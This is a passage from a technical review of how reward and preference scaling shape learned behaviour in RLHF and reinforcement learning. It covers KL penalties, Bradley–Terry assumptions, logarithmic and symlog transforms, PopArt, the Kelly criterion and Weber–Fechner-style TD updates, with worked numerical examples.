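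Such lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the reference model assigned to them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a longer answer tends to be far less likely.

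According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), preference collapse happens without the KL penalty, when the policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as a common way to preserve a model's diversity, but also mentions that Wang and colleagues (2023) blamed it for the loss of diversity.

The formula for the best policy explains both positions. Suppose raters split 51 to 49 and the reference model is neutral. Without a penalty, the trained model always gives the majority's answer, as Xiao and colleagues also prove. It gives that answer 98% of the time with β = 0.01, 60% with β = 0.1, and 51% with β = 1. So the penalty does protect diversity, but the usual values of β still exaggerate the majority relative to human opinion, and an uneven reference model adds its own bias. The policy reproduces human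 shares in general only if β = 1, with scores in Bradley–Terry units, and the reference model gives all the answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues consider the second condition practically impossible for a language model.

Slocum and colleagues get around this by splitting the penalty. The KL divergence combines an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, with a cross-entropy term, which keeps it close to the reference model. In standard training β multiplies both. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own weight, α, and the best policy becomes

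best π(y) = π₀(y)^(β/α) × w(y)^(1/α) / Z

Setting α = 1 leaves the worths unchanged, and a small β limits the reference model's influence. In the fruit example, if the reference model recommends apples 90% of the time, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give apples 74% of the time, close to the human rate of 70%.

Xiao and colleagues drop the reference model and maximise the reward plus the entropy. They prove that the entropy term is the only one that reproduces the reward model's preference shares, apart from additions that don't change the solution. In practice, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text when trained this way. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing among at each step) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The reward model had probably never learned to score gibberish. They then kept the entropy term only for answers that are reasonably likely under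 the reference model and used a KL-style penalty for the rest. Compared with standard training, this reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

A model should not always reproduce the share of raters who chose each answer. If 20% of raters choose a wrong answer to a sum, the model should not give that answer 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want the shares to match only on questions where the answer depends on opinion. In the dialogue data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. When disagreement is noise, sharpening the preferences works like a majority vote. The models Slocum and colleagues trained did best with α between the standard setting and 1, which gives proportional shares.

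### One exchange rate for every pair

In the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 1 always means 73%, whichever two answers are being compared. In other words, the log odds are linear in the gap, with the same slope for every pair. In 2024 Hong, Li and colleagues, in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, objected that this makes the scores too rigid, and gave each pair its own scale, τ:

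P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ)

Training sets τ for each pair between a lower and an upper limit. In theory the best gap is τ times the log odds, with τ at the lower limit when raters are divided and at the upper limit when they agree. Hong and colleagues illustrate the method with limits of 0.1 and 5, and in one of their settings τ switches between the limits at about 80% agreement. A pair with 60% agreement would then get a gap of 0.04 and a pair with 95% agreement a gap of 14.7, compared with 0.41 and 2.9 under Bradley–Terry.

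This is the reverse of logarithmic compression, because it shrinks small gaps and stretches large ones. It is also abrupt. At 79% agreement the gap would be 0.13, and at 81% it would be about 7. (Actual training is smoother. With text summaries, about 40% of pairs reached the upper limit and the others were spread out below it.)

Hong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using the true reward to generate the preference labels. The robots earned 6%, 9% and 28% more reward than those trained with the standard loss. The reward models predicted preferences about equally accurately, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from the sizes of the gaps. They also built the scale into DPO and used it to train Llama-2 7B. Claude 3, acting as judge, rated the resulting answers better more often than those from standard DPO.

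The summary data include raters' confidence on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average τ rose with confidence. In one pair, the rejected summary broke down into repeating the word "obnoxiously". Standard DPO learned a gap of 1.13 for this pair, and the adaptive version learned 30.4. For two nearly identical summaries, the gap was 0.385 with standard DPO and 0.031 with the adaptive version.

The method has little independent information about how strong a preference is, even though these examples look sensible. The training labels record only which answer won, so τ has to come from the gap the model has learned so far, and a wrongly confident model will stretch the wrong gaps. A stretched gap is also no longer the logarithm of the odds. Hong and colleagues discard τ once the reward model is trained, so the policy optimises the stretched scores, and the rule that the policy raises worths to the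 power 1/β no longer describes how it relates to human odds.

### Differences that raters miss

Xing's criticism concerns the raters. People may split 50–50 because two answers are equally good, or because one of them has a flaw that is hard to spot. Xing writes the log odds of a choice as

ln(odds of A over B) = η + a × Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after careful thought, a is the attention given to the comparison, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as one caused by the order of the answers. Suppose one plan has a hidden risk that makes it 4 points worse, but hurried raters give the comparison an attention of 0.1. With η at zero, the log odds are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and about 60% of raters choose the safer plan. Two plans that differ by 0.4 and receive full attention produce the same 60%, so Bradley–Terry training gives both pairs a reward gap of 0.4.

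More labels of the same kind will not separate reward, attention and pull, because many combinations of the three fit the same choices equally well. Low attention also means we need more labels, even when we know how low it is. The minimum number needed to find out which answer is better grows with 1/a², where a is attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

Decision times could supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This result may not carry over to essays, which are more complex to judge than angles, and a rater may also decide quickly out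 of carelessness.

If attention varies from pair to pair, Bradley–Terry scores can even put the answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the fitted scores rank B first.

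The log odds in this example are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and 0.4 for A over C. If they came from a single set of scores, the first two would add up to the third. Xing shows that a set of scores can fit a set of comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A.

Xing tested this on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could represent it, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The practical loss is also tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison before correcting for noise. Xing accepts that cycles can also arise without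 inattention, since the votes pool many prompts and voters.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the scores predict. This runs against the attention explanation, because if such models are hard to tell apart, votes between them should be closer to 50–50 than predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. The log odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between different sizes of one model generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

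The economist Gérard Debreu had raised this problem for Luce's theory in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than you would expect from their overall appeal. Thurstone's model can represent this if similar options share some noise. A voter who dislikes one Llama model's style probably dislikes the other's too, and the shared dislike cancels out of the comparison. Related models also tied more often, in 43 to 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models, so voters saw either no difference or a clear one.

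Near-copies also cause problems when there are more than two options. Suppose coffee has a worth of 3 and tea a worth of 1, so tea's share is 25%. Under Luce's axiom, adding a second, almost identical coffee cuts tea's share to 1/7, or 14%, but we would expect the new coffee to take customers mainly from the first. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by having four language-model judges choose among three answers, two of them from related models. When they pooled the choices over all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges.

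Allowing for family relationships barely changed the Arena's ranking, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. These relationships may matter more for reward models, which often learn from pairs of answers that the same language model wrote to the same prompt. If such pairs behave like sibling models, a fixed scale would misstate the gaps between them. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion of the data alone, and Bakshi and colleagues leave the question open.

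## What a logarithm does to an agent's goal

Some rewards, such as game points or money earned, have a true zero, unlike preference scores. Such a reward has a meaningful logarithm as long as it is positive. Taking the logarithm can still change the agent's goal, depending on whether the agent takes it before or after averaging over possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 10 and a gamble that pays 100 one time in five and 1 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8, so an agent that maximizes expected reward gambles. If a developer replaces each reward with its natural logarithm, the sure option is worth ln 10 = 2.30 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × ln 100 + 0.8 × ln 1 = 0.92, so the agent takes the sure 10. The gamble is now worth the same as a sure reward of about 2.5, because ln 2.5 = 0.92.

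If the agent averages the rewards first and then takes the logarithm, it compares ln 20.8 = 3.03 with ln 10 = 2.30 and still gambles. A logarithm is an increasing function, so it cannot change which average is larger. If the agent instead takes the logarithm of each outcome before averaging, the 100 shrinks far more than the 10, and the choice reverses.

### Changes that keep the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Taking the logarithm of each policy's expected return also preserves the ranking, if the returns are positive and the agent chooses once between whole policies. If the agent adds that logarithm to something else, such as a KL penalty or the result of another task, then the sizes of the differences between policies affect the ranking.

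Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all courses of action last equally long. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze. Adding 2 to each reward gives it a point per step, and its best policy is then never to leave. A safe way to add to rewards is potential shaping. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), which is 0 for final situations, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

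new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The rewards added by potential shaping cancel out over a whole run, except for −Φ of the starting situation, which the agent cannot influence. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best policies, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

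No ordinary reward can rank all policies by the average logarithm of the return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a developer who prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that an ordinary reward can rank all policies by the average of an increasing function of the return only if that function is linear. An ordinary reward depends only on the present situation and action, whereas under a logarithm another 10 points are worth 0.69 to an agent that has already collected 10 and 0.095 to one that has collected 100.

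If the developer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, some ordinary reward can nearly always make it so. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking of policies matters more, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

One remedy is to include the total reward collected so far in the agent's state, an idea that *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces to Bäuerle and Ott. Another is to track the probabilities of all possible returns instead of only the average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that this kind of planning can maximise the average of any function of the return in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

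### When gains compound

A developer may want the agent's goal to change. A self-driving car could earn a high average return if half its journeys were very fast and the other half ended in a crash, but a passenger cares about the journey they are on (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*). A logarithm, like the one Bernoulli proposed for money, makes an agent avoid such gambles.

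A second argument for the logarithm doesn't depend on a preference for safety, but it applies only when winnings multiply from one round to the next. Suppose instead that the agent faces the opening choice 1,000 times and its rewards add up. The sure option brings 10,000 points, and the gamble brings about 20,800, give or take 1,250. An agent that maximises the logarithm of each reward takes the sure option every time, so it ends up with about half the points.

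Now suppose the rewards are factors that multiply the agent's money each round. The sure option multiplies it by 10. The gamble multiplies it by 100 in about a fifth of the rounds and leaves it unchanged in the others, which over a long run is equivalent to multiplying it by 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 per round. The agent that maximises the average logarithm almost certainly ends up richer, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

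The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, applies this reasoning to bets. Baumann and colleagues tested it on an agent that starts with 100 points and can bet any fraction F of them on a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so the expected total is highest when the agent bets everything. But one head and one tail together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run an agent that bets everything loses about 5% per round. The average logarithm of growth per round is

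½ [ln(1 + 0.5F) + ln(1 − 0.4F)] = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

This is highest at F = 0.25, where a typical run grows by 0.6% per round.

Baumann and colleagues trained agents on this game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. With ordinary rewards, the median final total was 0.00025 points and the mean was 115. They then rewarded the agent with the change in the logarithm of its total, which an ordinary per-round reward can express here because growth in a round depends only on the bet and the coin. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. (Betting exactly a quarter every time would give a median of nearly 50,000, so even this agent had not found the best policy.)

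The policy trained on ordinary rewards did achieve its objective. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean wealth rose to about 48,000, because a few runs made enormous gains. Someone who pools the winnings of very many agents might reasonably want that, but someone with a single agent will nearly always end up with almost nothing.

Researchers call the coin game non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many parallel runs differs from the average over one long run. Ole Peters and others have built a research programme, "ergodicity economics", on this distinction. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) criticises the older theory for averaging over possible outcomes and leaving out what happens to one person over time. On this view the logarithm follows from the way wealth grows, not from perception or taste, so Baumann and colleagues think the approach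 suits machines too. The right function then depends on the task. When they tried an exponential function common in risk-averse reinforcement learning, the agent learned to bet nothing.

Some economists criticise the programme. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes it as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification" and argues that maximising growth is always incompatible with expected utility theory. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that it has produced few testable implications. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted people's choices better. A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, since the arithmetic of the coin game holds either way. The developer does have to decide whether gains in the task multiply and whether the long run of a single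 agent is what matters.

Some examples in this literature don't need a logarithm. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed. Because a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips, and an ordinary agent that looks far enough ahead will choose it.

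The 2026 paper reviews three ways of training an agent for long-run growth. One is to have a program learn a suitable transformation from the agent's past returns. Another is to maximise a mixture, (1 − λ) × expected return + λ × long-run growth rate, where λ sets the balance. The third is to have the agent practise the same bet many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the compounding. All three beat ordinary training on the coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

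In standard language-model training, a good answer to one prompt doesn't multiply the reward for the next, so the growth argument for taking logarithms doesn't apply.

### Zero and negative rewards

Zero and negative rewards are a problem even for a developer who wants a cautious agent. If the gamble could pay 0 instead of 1, its expected logarithm would be minus infinity, so the agent would refuse it even if it paid a million 99% of the time.

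Adding a constant to every reward before taking logarithms avoids the infinity, but the constant then determines how cautious the agent is, and the task provides no basis for choosing it. If we add 1 to every reward in the opening example, the sure option still has the higher expected logarithm, 2.40 against 1.48. If we add 100, the gamble has the higher one, 4.75 against 4.70.

Another fix is a signed logarithm, which turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into −ln(x + 1). Suppose the opening numbers are losses, so that the agent must accept either a sure loss of 10 or a gamble that loses 100 one time in five and 1 otherwise. The gamble has a larger expected loss, 20.8, but its signed logarithms average −1.48, against −2.40 for the sure loss, so the agent gambles. A signed logarithm therefore makes an agent cautious about gains but willing to gamble on losses, which is bad when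 rare disasters are the main worry.

### Learning across reward sizes

Engineers have mostly used logarithms and similar functions to let one algorithm learn tasks with very different reward sizes, preferably without changing the agent's goal. Many of their methods date from 2015 to 2019, when researchers were training agents on dozens of Atari video games.

A neural network typically learns values by reducing its squared error, so larger values cause larger adjustments to its weights. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) calculated that doubling the values quadruples the adjustments in every layer except the last. A learning rate that suits a game with rewards of 1 may therefore fail in a game with rewards of 1,000.

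DQN, a 2015 program that learned many Atari games with the same settings, clipped its rewards, replacing every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points and eating a pellet 25, but a clipped agent receives 1 for either. It therefore tries to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues point out in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) that in bowling, such an agent has no reason to prefer knocking down ten pins to knocking down one.

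Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called PopArt instead. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets, and trains the network on

scaled target = (target − μ) / σ

When μ and σ change, PopArt also changes the weights w and the constant b of the network's last layer:

w_new = (σ/σ_new) × w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

PopArt keeps the network's predictions unchanged when it updates the mean μ and scale σ used for normalization. Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10 and the network's scaled output is 0.5, which represents a value of 25. If μ rises to 40 and σ to 50, the output becomes −0.3, which still represents 25. PopArt doesn't change the rewards, so the agent's goal stays the same.

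An improved version of DQN did at least as well with PopArt as with clipping in 32 of 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, the mean gain was 34 points but the median gain was only 0.4, so a minority of games account for most of the improvement. With PopArt, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent shot down a mothership for a quick, large reward, but scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor, which made both agents look only about a dozen seconds ahead.

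Later work suggests that PopArt is not always needed. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, a training method that adapts the size of each update, seems to cancel much of the difference in reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a standard agent with and without PopArt on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. At the normal scale, the agent scored 0.97 with PopArt and 0.99 without it. At 1,000, it scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. At 0.001, neither version did much better than random play, so PopArt helped only at the largest scale.

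Pohlen and colleagues compress values with a function that behaves roughly like a square root:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

It turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into 199. To build a learning target, the agent undoes the compression on its estimate for the next situation, adds the reward, and compresses the total again:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(next estimate))

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this compression keeps the best policy if nothing in the environment is random. With randomness, the network averages compressed values, so the agent's choices can change. In the opening example, h gives the sure 10 a value of 2.42 and the gamble an average of 2.35, so the agent takes the sure option. The complete system beat the average human in 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from human demonstrations and used other new techniques, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the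 compression.

### A logarithm that keeps the goal

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use a logarithm without changing what the agent pursues. They wanted agents to learn well with low discount factors. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.12 from 20 steps away and 0.005 from 50. The differences between good and bad actions shrink in the same way, and van Seijen and colleagues argue that a network copes badly when these differences vary so much in size. On a logarithmic scale, each extra step subtracts the same amount. Their agent therefore stores

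f(x) = c × ln(x + γᵏ) + d

where x is the ordinary value, and c and d set the scale and the starting point. The term γᵏ keeps the logarithm defined at zero. It also sets roughly the smallest value that the agent can still represent accurately, which is that of a reward of 1 lying k steps ahead.

Averaging these logarithms would undervalue random rewards, so van Seijen and colleagues average in two stages. After each outcome, the agent converts its stored estimate back to the ordinary scale and moves the converted value a fraction β_reg of the way towards the outcome. It then takes the logarithm of the new value and moves the stored estimate a second fraction of the way towards that logarithm.

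In the opening gamble, the first stage does nothing useful when β_reg = 1, and the estimate settles around 2.5, well below the sure 10. With β_reg = 0.1 it settles near 17, and with 0.01 near 20.4, close to the true average of 20.8. (These figures assume that the second fraction is small and leave out γᵏ.) Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the ordinary values if β_reg gradually shrinks to zero. To handle negative rewards, the agent learns the sizes of gains and losses separately, converts both back, and subtracts the losses from the gains.

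In a test task with 50 positions in a row and a reward at each end, ordinary learning failed at low discount factors when the network had to generalise between positions. The logarithmic version performed well at all of those discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues also added the logarithmic mapping to DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games. The modified DQN performed best with a discount factor of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the original, but much lower factors such as 0.5 didn't improve results.

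### Symlog in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a more recent and more general system that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). With one set of settings, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

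DreamerV3 uses a signed logarithm called symlog, and its inverse, symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)
symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

Symlog turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9, and it hardly changes numbers near zero. For numerical observations, such as readings from a robot's joints, the network learns to predict the symlog of each number by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

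The same procedure would go wrong for random rewards. The gamble's symlogs average 1.48, which converts back to a value of 3.4, so the agent would refuse the gamble. Hafner and colleagues therefore use a different method for rewards and returns. The network assigns probabilities to fixed values, or bins, whose spacing grows exponentially, and its prediction is the average of the bins' ordinary values weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring bins are at 8 and 12, an outcome of 10 counts as half of each. After enough gambles, the network puts about 20% of the probability near 100 and 80% near 1, and predicts about 20.8. The size of each adjustment depends on the probabilities, not the bins' values, so a very large reward doesn't cause a very large adjustment.

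The table shows how an agent would value the two opening options under each method, on the scale that it uses to choose.

| Method | Sure 10 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 10 | 20.8 | Gamble |
| Logarithm of each reward | 2.30 | 0.92 | Sure option |
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| PopArt | 10 | 20.8 | Gamble |
| Square-root-like rescaling | 2.42 | 2.35 | Sure option |
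| Logarithmic mapping, with β_reg = 0.1 | 10 | About 17 | Gamble |
| DreamerV3's bins | 10 | 20.8 | Gamble |

DreamerV3 also rescales returns before it uses them to improve the policy. The agent receives a small bonus for varying its actions, which large returns would otherwise outweigh. The algorithm divides returns by S, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only when S is above 1. Small returns are therefore not scaled up, so the agent keeps exploring where rewards are rare. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how policies rank by return, but it does change the bonus's weight relative to returns.

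Hafner and colleagues removed the components one at a time on 14 tasks. The objective that trains the world model's predictions mattered most on average, followed by the rescaling of returns and the exponentially spaced bins. Each component was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

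## Learning updates that shrink as value grows

A developer can also rescale the learning updates and leave rewards and values unchanged. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* (Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule under which the same TD error changes a large value less than a small one, in line with Weber's and Fechner's laws.

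### From "optimality" to a logarithm

The derivation uses control as inference, a framework that treats choosing good actions as a problem of estimating probabilities. Each situation is either "optimal" or not, and a higher value V makes it more likely to be optimal:

p(V) = e^(β(V − M))

M is the highest possible value, so the probability never exceeds 1. The number β sets how fast the probability falls as the value drops below M, and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the probability is 0.90 for a situation 1 point below M and 0.37 for one 10 points below.

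One step later the agent has a better estimate, T, and the TD error is T − V. The agent now has two probabilities, p(V) and p(T), and it adjusts V to reduce the KL divergence between them. Working out the direction of that adjustment and dividing out a common factor gives

update = (1 − λ)(T − V) + λ ln[(1 − p(V)) / (1 − p(T))], where λ = 1/(1 + β)

The first term is the ordinary TD error. According to *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (Kobayashi, 2021), earlier derivations dropped the second term because it contains M, which is normally unknown. If β grows without limit, λ shrinks to zero and only the TD error remains. Ordinary TD learning is then the special case in which anything short of the maximum counts as not optimal.

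Takahashi and colleagues kept the second term and looked at what it does near the maximum. For small x, e^(−x) is about 1 − x, so 1 − p(V) is about β(M − V). The β cancels, and the logarithm becomes

ln[(M − V) / (M − T)]

This is the natural log of the ratio of the old distance from the bound M to the new one. If M is 20, a rise from 18 to 19 halves the distance and gives 0.69, while a rise from 8 to 9 gives only 0.087. The agent is most sensitive to gains just below the best possible value, and the calculation requires knowing that value.

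### Why rewards and punishments are separate

An agent could estimate M from experience, but the estimate would keep changing and would probably be too low. Takahashi and colleagues instead split the feedback into rewards, which are never below 0, and punishments, which are never above 0. The agent learns a separate value and a separate policy for each. (They also multiply returns by 1 − γ, which keeps values in the same range as single rewards, so a bound on one is a bound on the other.)

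For punishments, M is 0. An improvement from −2 to −1 gives a log term of about ln 2, and so does one from −0.2 to −0.1, so the agent keeps working to reduce punishments that are already small.

Because rewards have a known minimum but no known maximum, Takahashi and colleagues borrowed a step from Kobayashi's *DROP* (2024) and defined the probability of *not* being optimal as e^(−βV). The same approximation then turns the log term into ln(T/V).

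The robot can only take one action at a time, so the agent draws its action from a mixture of the two policies, with more weight on the policy whose value is larger in magnitude. An extra penalty keeps the policies from drifting apart.

The strength of the effect depends on a setting, β₀. The algorithm divides β₀ by a slowly changing estimate of the largest recent reward to get β. The table gives the full update, with both terms, when the largest recent reward is 20.

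| β₀ | Update from 1 to 2 | Update from 10 to 11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Infinite (ordinary TD learning) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule needs a meaningful zero, so it does not suit a reward model's scores. Adding a constant to them would turn some punishments into rewards.

### Random outcomes

The logarithm applies to the update, not to the rewards. In a deterministic task, the agent learns the same values as an ordinary agent, because the update is zero only when T equals V.

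With random outcomes, learning settles where the updates average to zero, which is usually not at the average return. The earlier gamble, which pays 100 one time in five and 1 otherwise, has an average of 20.8. If the largest reward is taken to be 100, the rule settles at about 2.5 with β₀ = 0.1, and at about 8 even with β₀ = 10. The policy learns from the same updates, so the agent would prefer a sure 10 to the gamble.

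For punishments, the error goes the other way. If the same amounts were losses, the gamble would have a learned value of about −2.5, and the agent would choose it over a sure loss of 10, as it would with a signed logarithm. This matters more here because the method's main attraction is that it keeps punishments down. Takahashi and colleagues did not test any tasks with rare, severe punishments. Van Seijen's logarithmic mapping avoids the problem by averaging on the ordinary scale before taking the logarithm, and a similar step might work here.

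### The pendulum and the valve

In the first test, the agent had to swing a simulated pendulum upright. It earned up to 2 points per step for keeping it upright and received punishments for speed and force, which grew larger as the pendulum neared the top. Takahashi and colleagues trained 50 agents from different random starts at each of the four settings in the table.

The agent learned the task at all four settings. At β₀ = 0.1, punishment rose less during learning, but reward also improved more slowly. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the strong push towards zero punishment discouraged the agent from exploring. When they then used β₀ = 10 for rewards and 0.1 for punishments, punishment stayed low and reward reached the ordinary level with only a short delay.

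In the second, harder task, a simulated hand with three fingers, each with three joints, had to turn a valve as far as possible without moving its fingers far from their starting posture. β₀ was 0.5, since 0.1 had seemed too extreme and 1 too weak, and each condition had 20 training runs. Log scaling of rewards alone slowed reward learning, though the hand moved less and so collected less punishment. Log scaling of punishments alone did best. Punishment improved from about the 4,000th episode, and reward rose faster than in the other conditions, probably because the fingers stayed in a useful range.

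Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rule speeds up the start of reward learning. But in their two simulations, log scaling of rewards slowed learning in the valve task and apparently in the pendulum task too. Their support comes from the third experiment, in which a real robot hand had to turn the valve half a turn. There they applied log scaling to rewards and punishments at once, because separate runs would have cost too much. The log-scaled agent's reward was higher than the ordinary agent's throughout training, and its punishment was slightly worse.

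Five models were trained with each method, and each model then attempted the task ten times. The log-scaled models finished within 45 degrees of the target in 41 of 50 attempts, and the ordinary models did so in 35 of 50.

That gap is weak evidence. Even if all 100 attempts were independent, two equally good methods would produce a difference at least this large about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −5 to +29 percentage points. The attempts are probably not independent, because each trained model made ten of them. If attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about −20 to +44 points. The gap is only six attempts, so one badly trained model among the five trained the ordinary way could account for it. Reliably detecting a true difference of 12 points would take roughly 195 independent attempts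 per method.

The simulated result on punishments is better supported, with 20 runs per condition. It also suggests that a developer should choose the scaling separately for each signal.

### Other rules from the same framework

The framework accepts any increasing function that turns values into probabilities, and Kobayashi's 2021 paper calls the exponential an example, so the derivation doesn't show that Weber's law is built into reinforcement learning.

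In that paper, Kobayashi also swapped the two probabilities in the KL divergence. Because the divergence is not symmetric, this changes the update to τ(e^((T − V)/τ) − 1), where τ is 1/β. With τ = 1, a TD error of +1 gives an update of 1.72 and a TD error of −1 gives −0.63. An agent using this rule learns more from good surprises than from bad ones, but for a given TD error, the size of its current value doesn't affect the update.

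In a follow-up, *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, Kobayashi (2026) replaces the exponential with the S-shaped function σ, because an exponential can exceed 1, and so stop being a probability, if the estimated maximum is too low. With the KL divergence in the order that Takahashi and colleagues used, the log terms cancel exactly, and the value update is the TD error multiplied by a weight proportional to σ(1 − σ).

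The weight is largest in the middle of the value range and shrinks toward both ends. In the simplest version, at Kobayashi's usual setting, a TD error at either end gets about 7% of the weight it would get in the middle. This rule produces almost no learning near zero reward, where learning is fastest under the Weber–Fechner rule.

The difference arises because Kobayashi wanted to ignore TD errors that are probably noise. A rule based on ln(T/V) magnifies noise around small values, giving a random move from 0.01 to 0.02 the same effect as a real improvement from 1 to 2. The final version of Kobayashi's rule divides the value range into five levels and blends the forward and reverse KL divergences. Over 28 training runs per method on simulated robots, it was more stable than ordinary learning, including with noise added to the rewards. Kobayashi did not compare it with the Weber–Fechner rule.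 He suggests it may suit rewards learned from human preferences, which contain estimation errors.

### Dopamine

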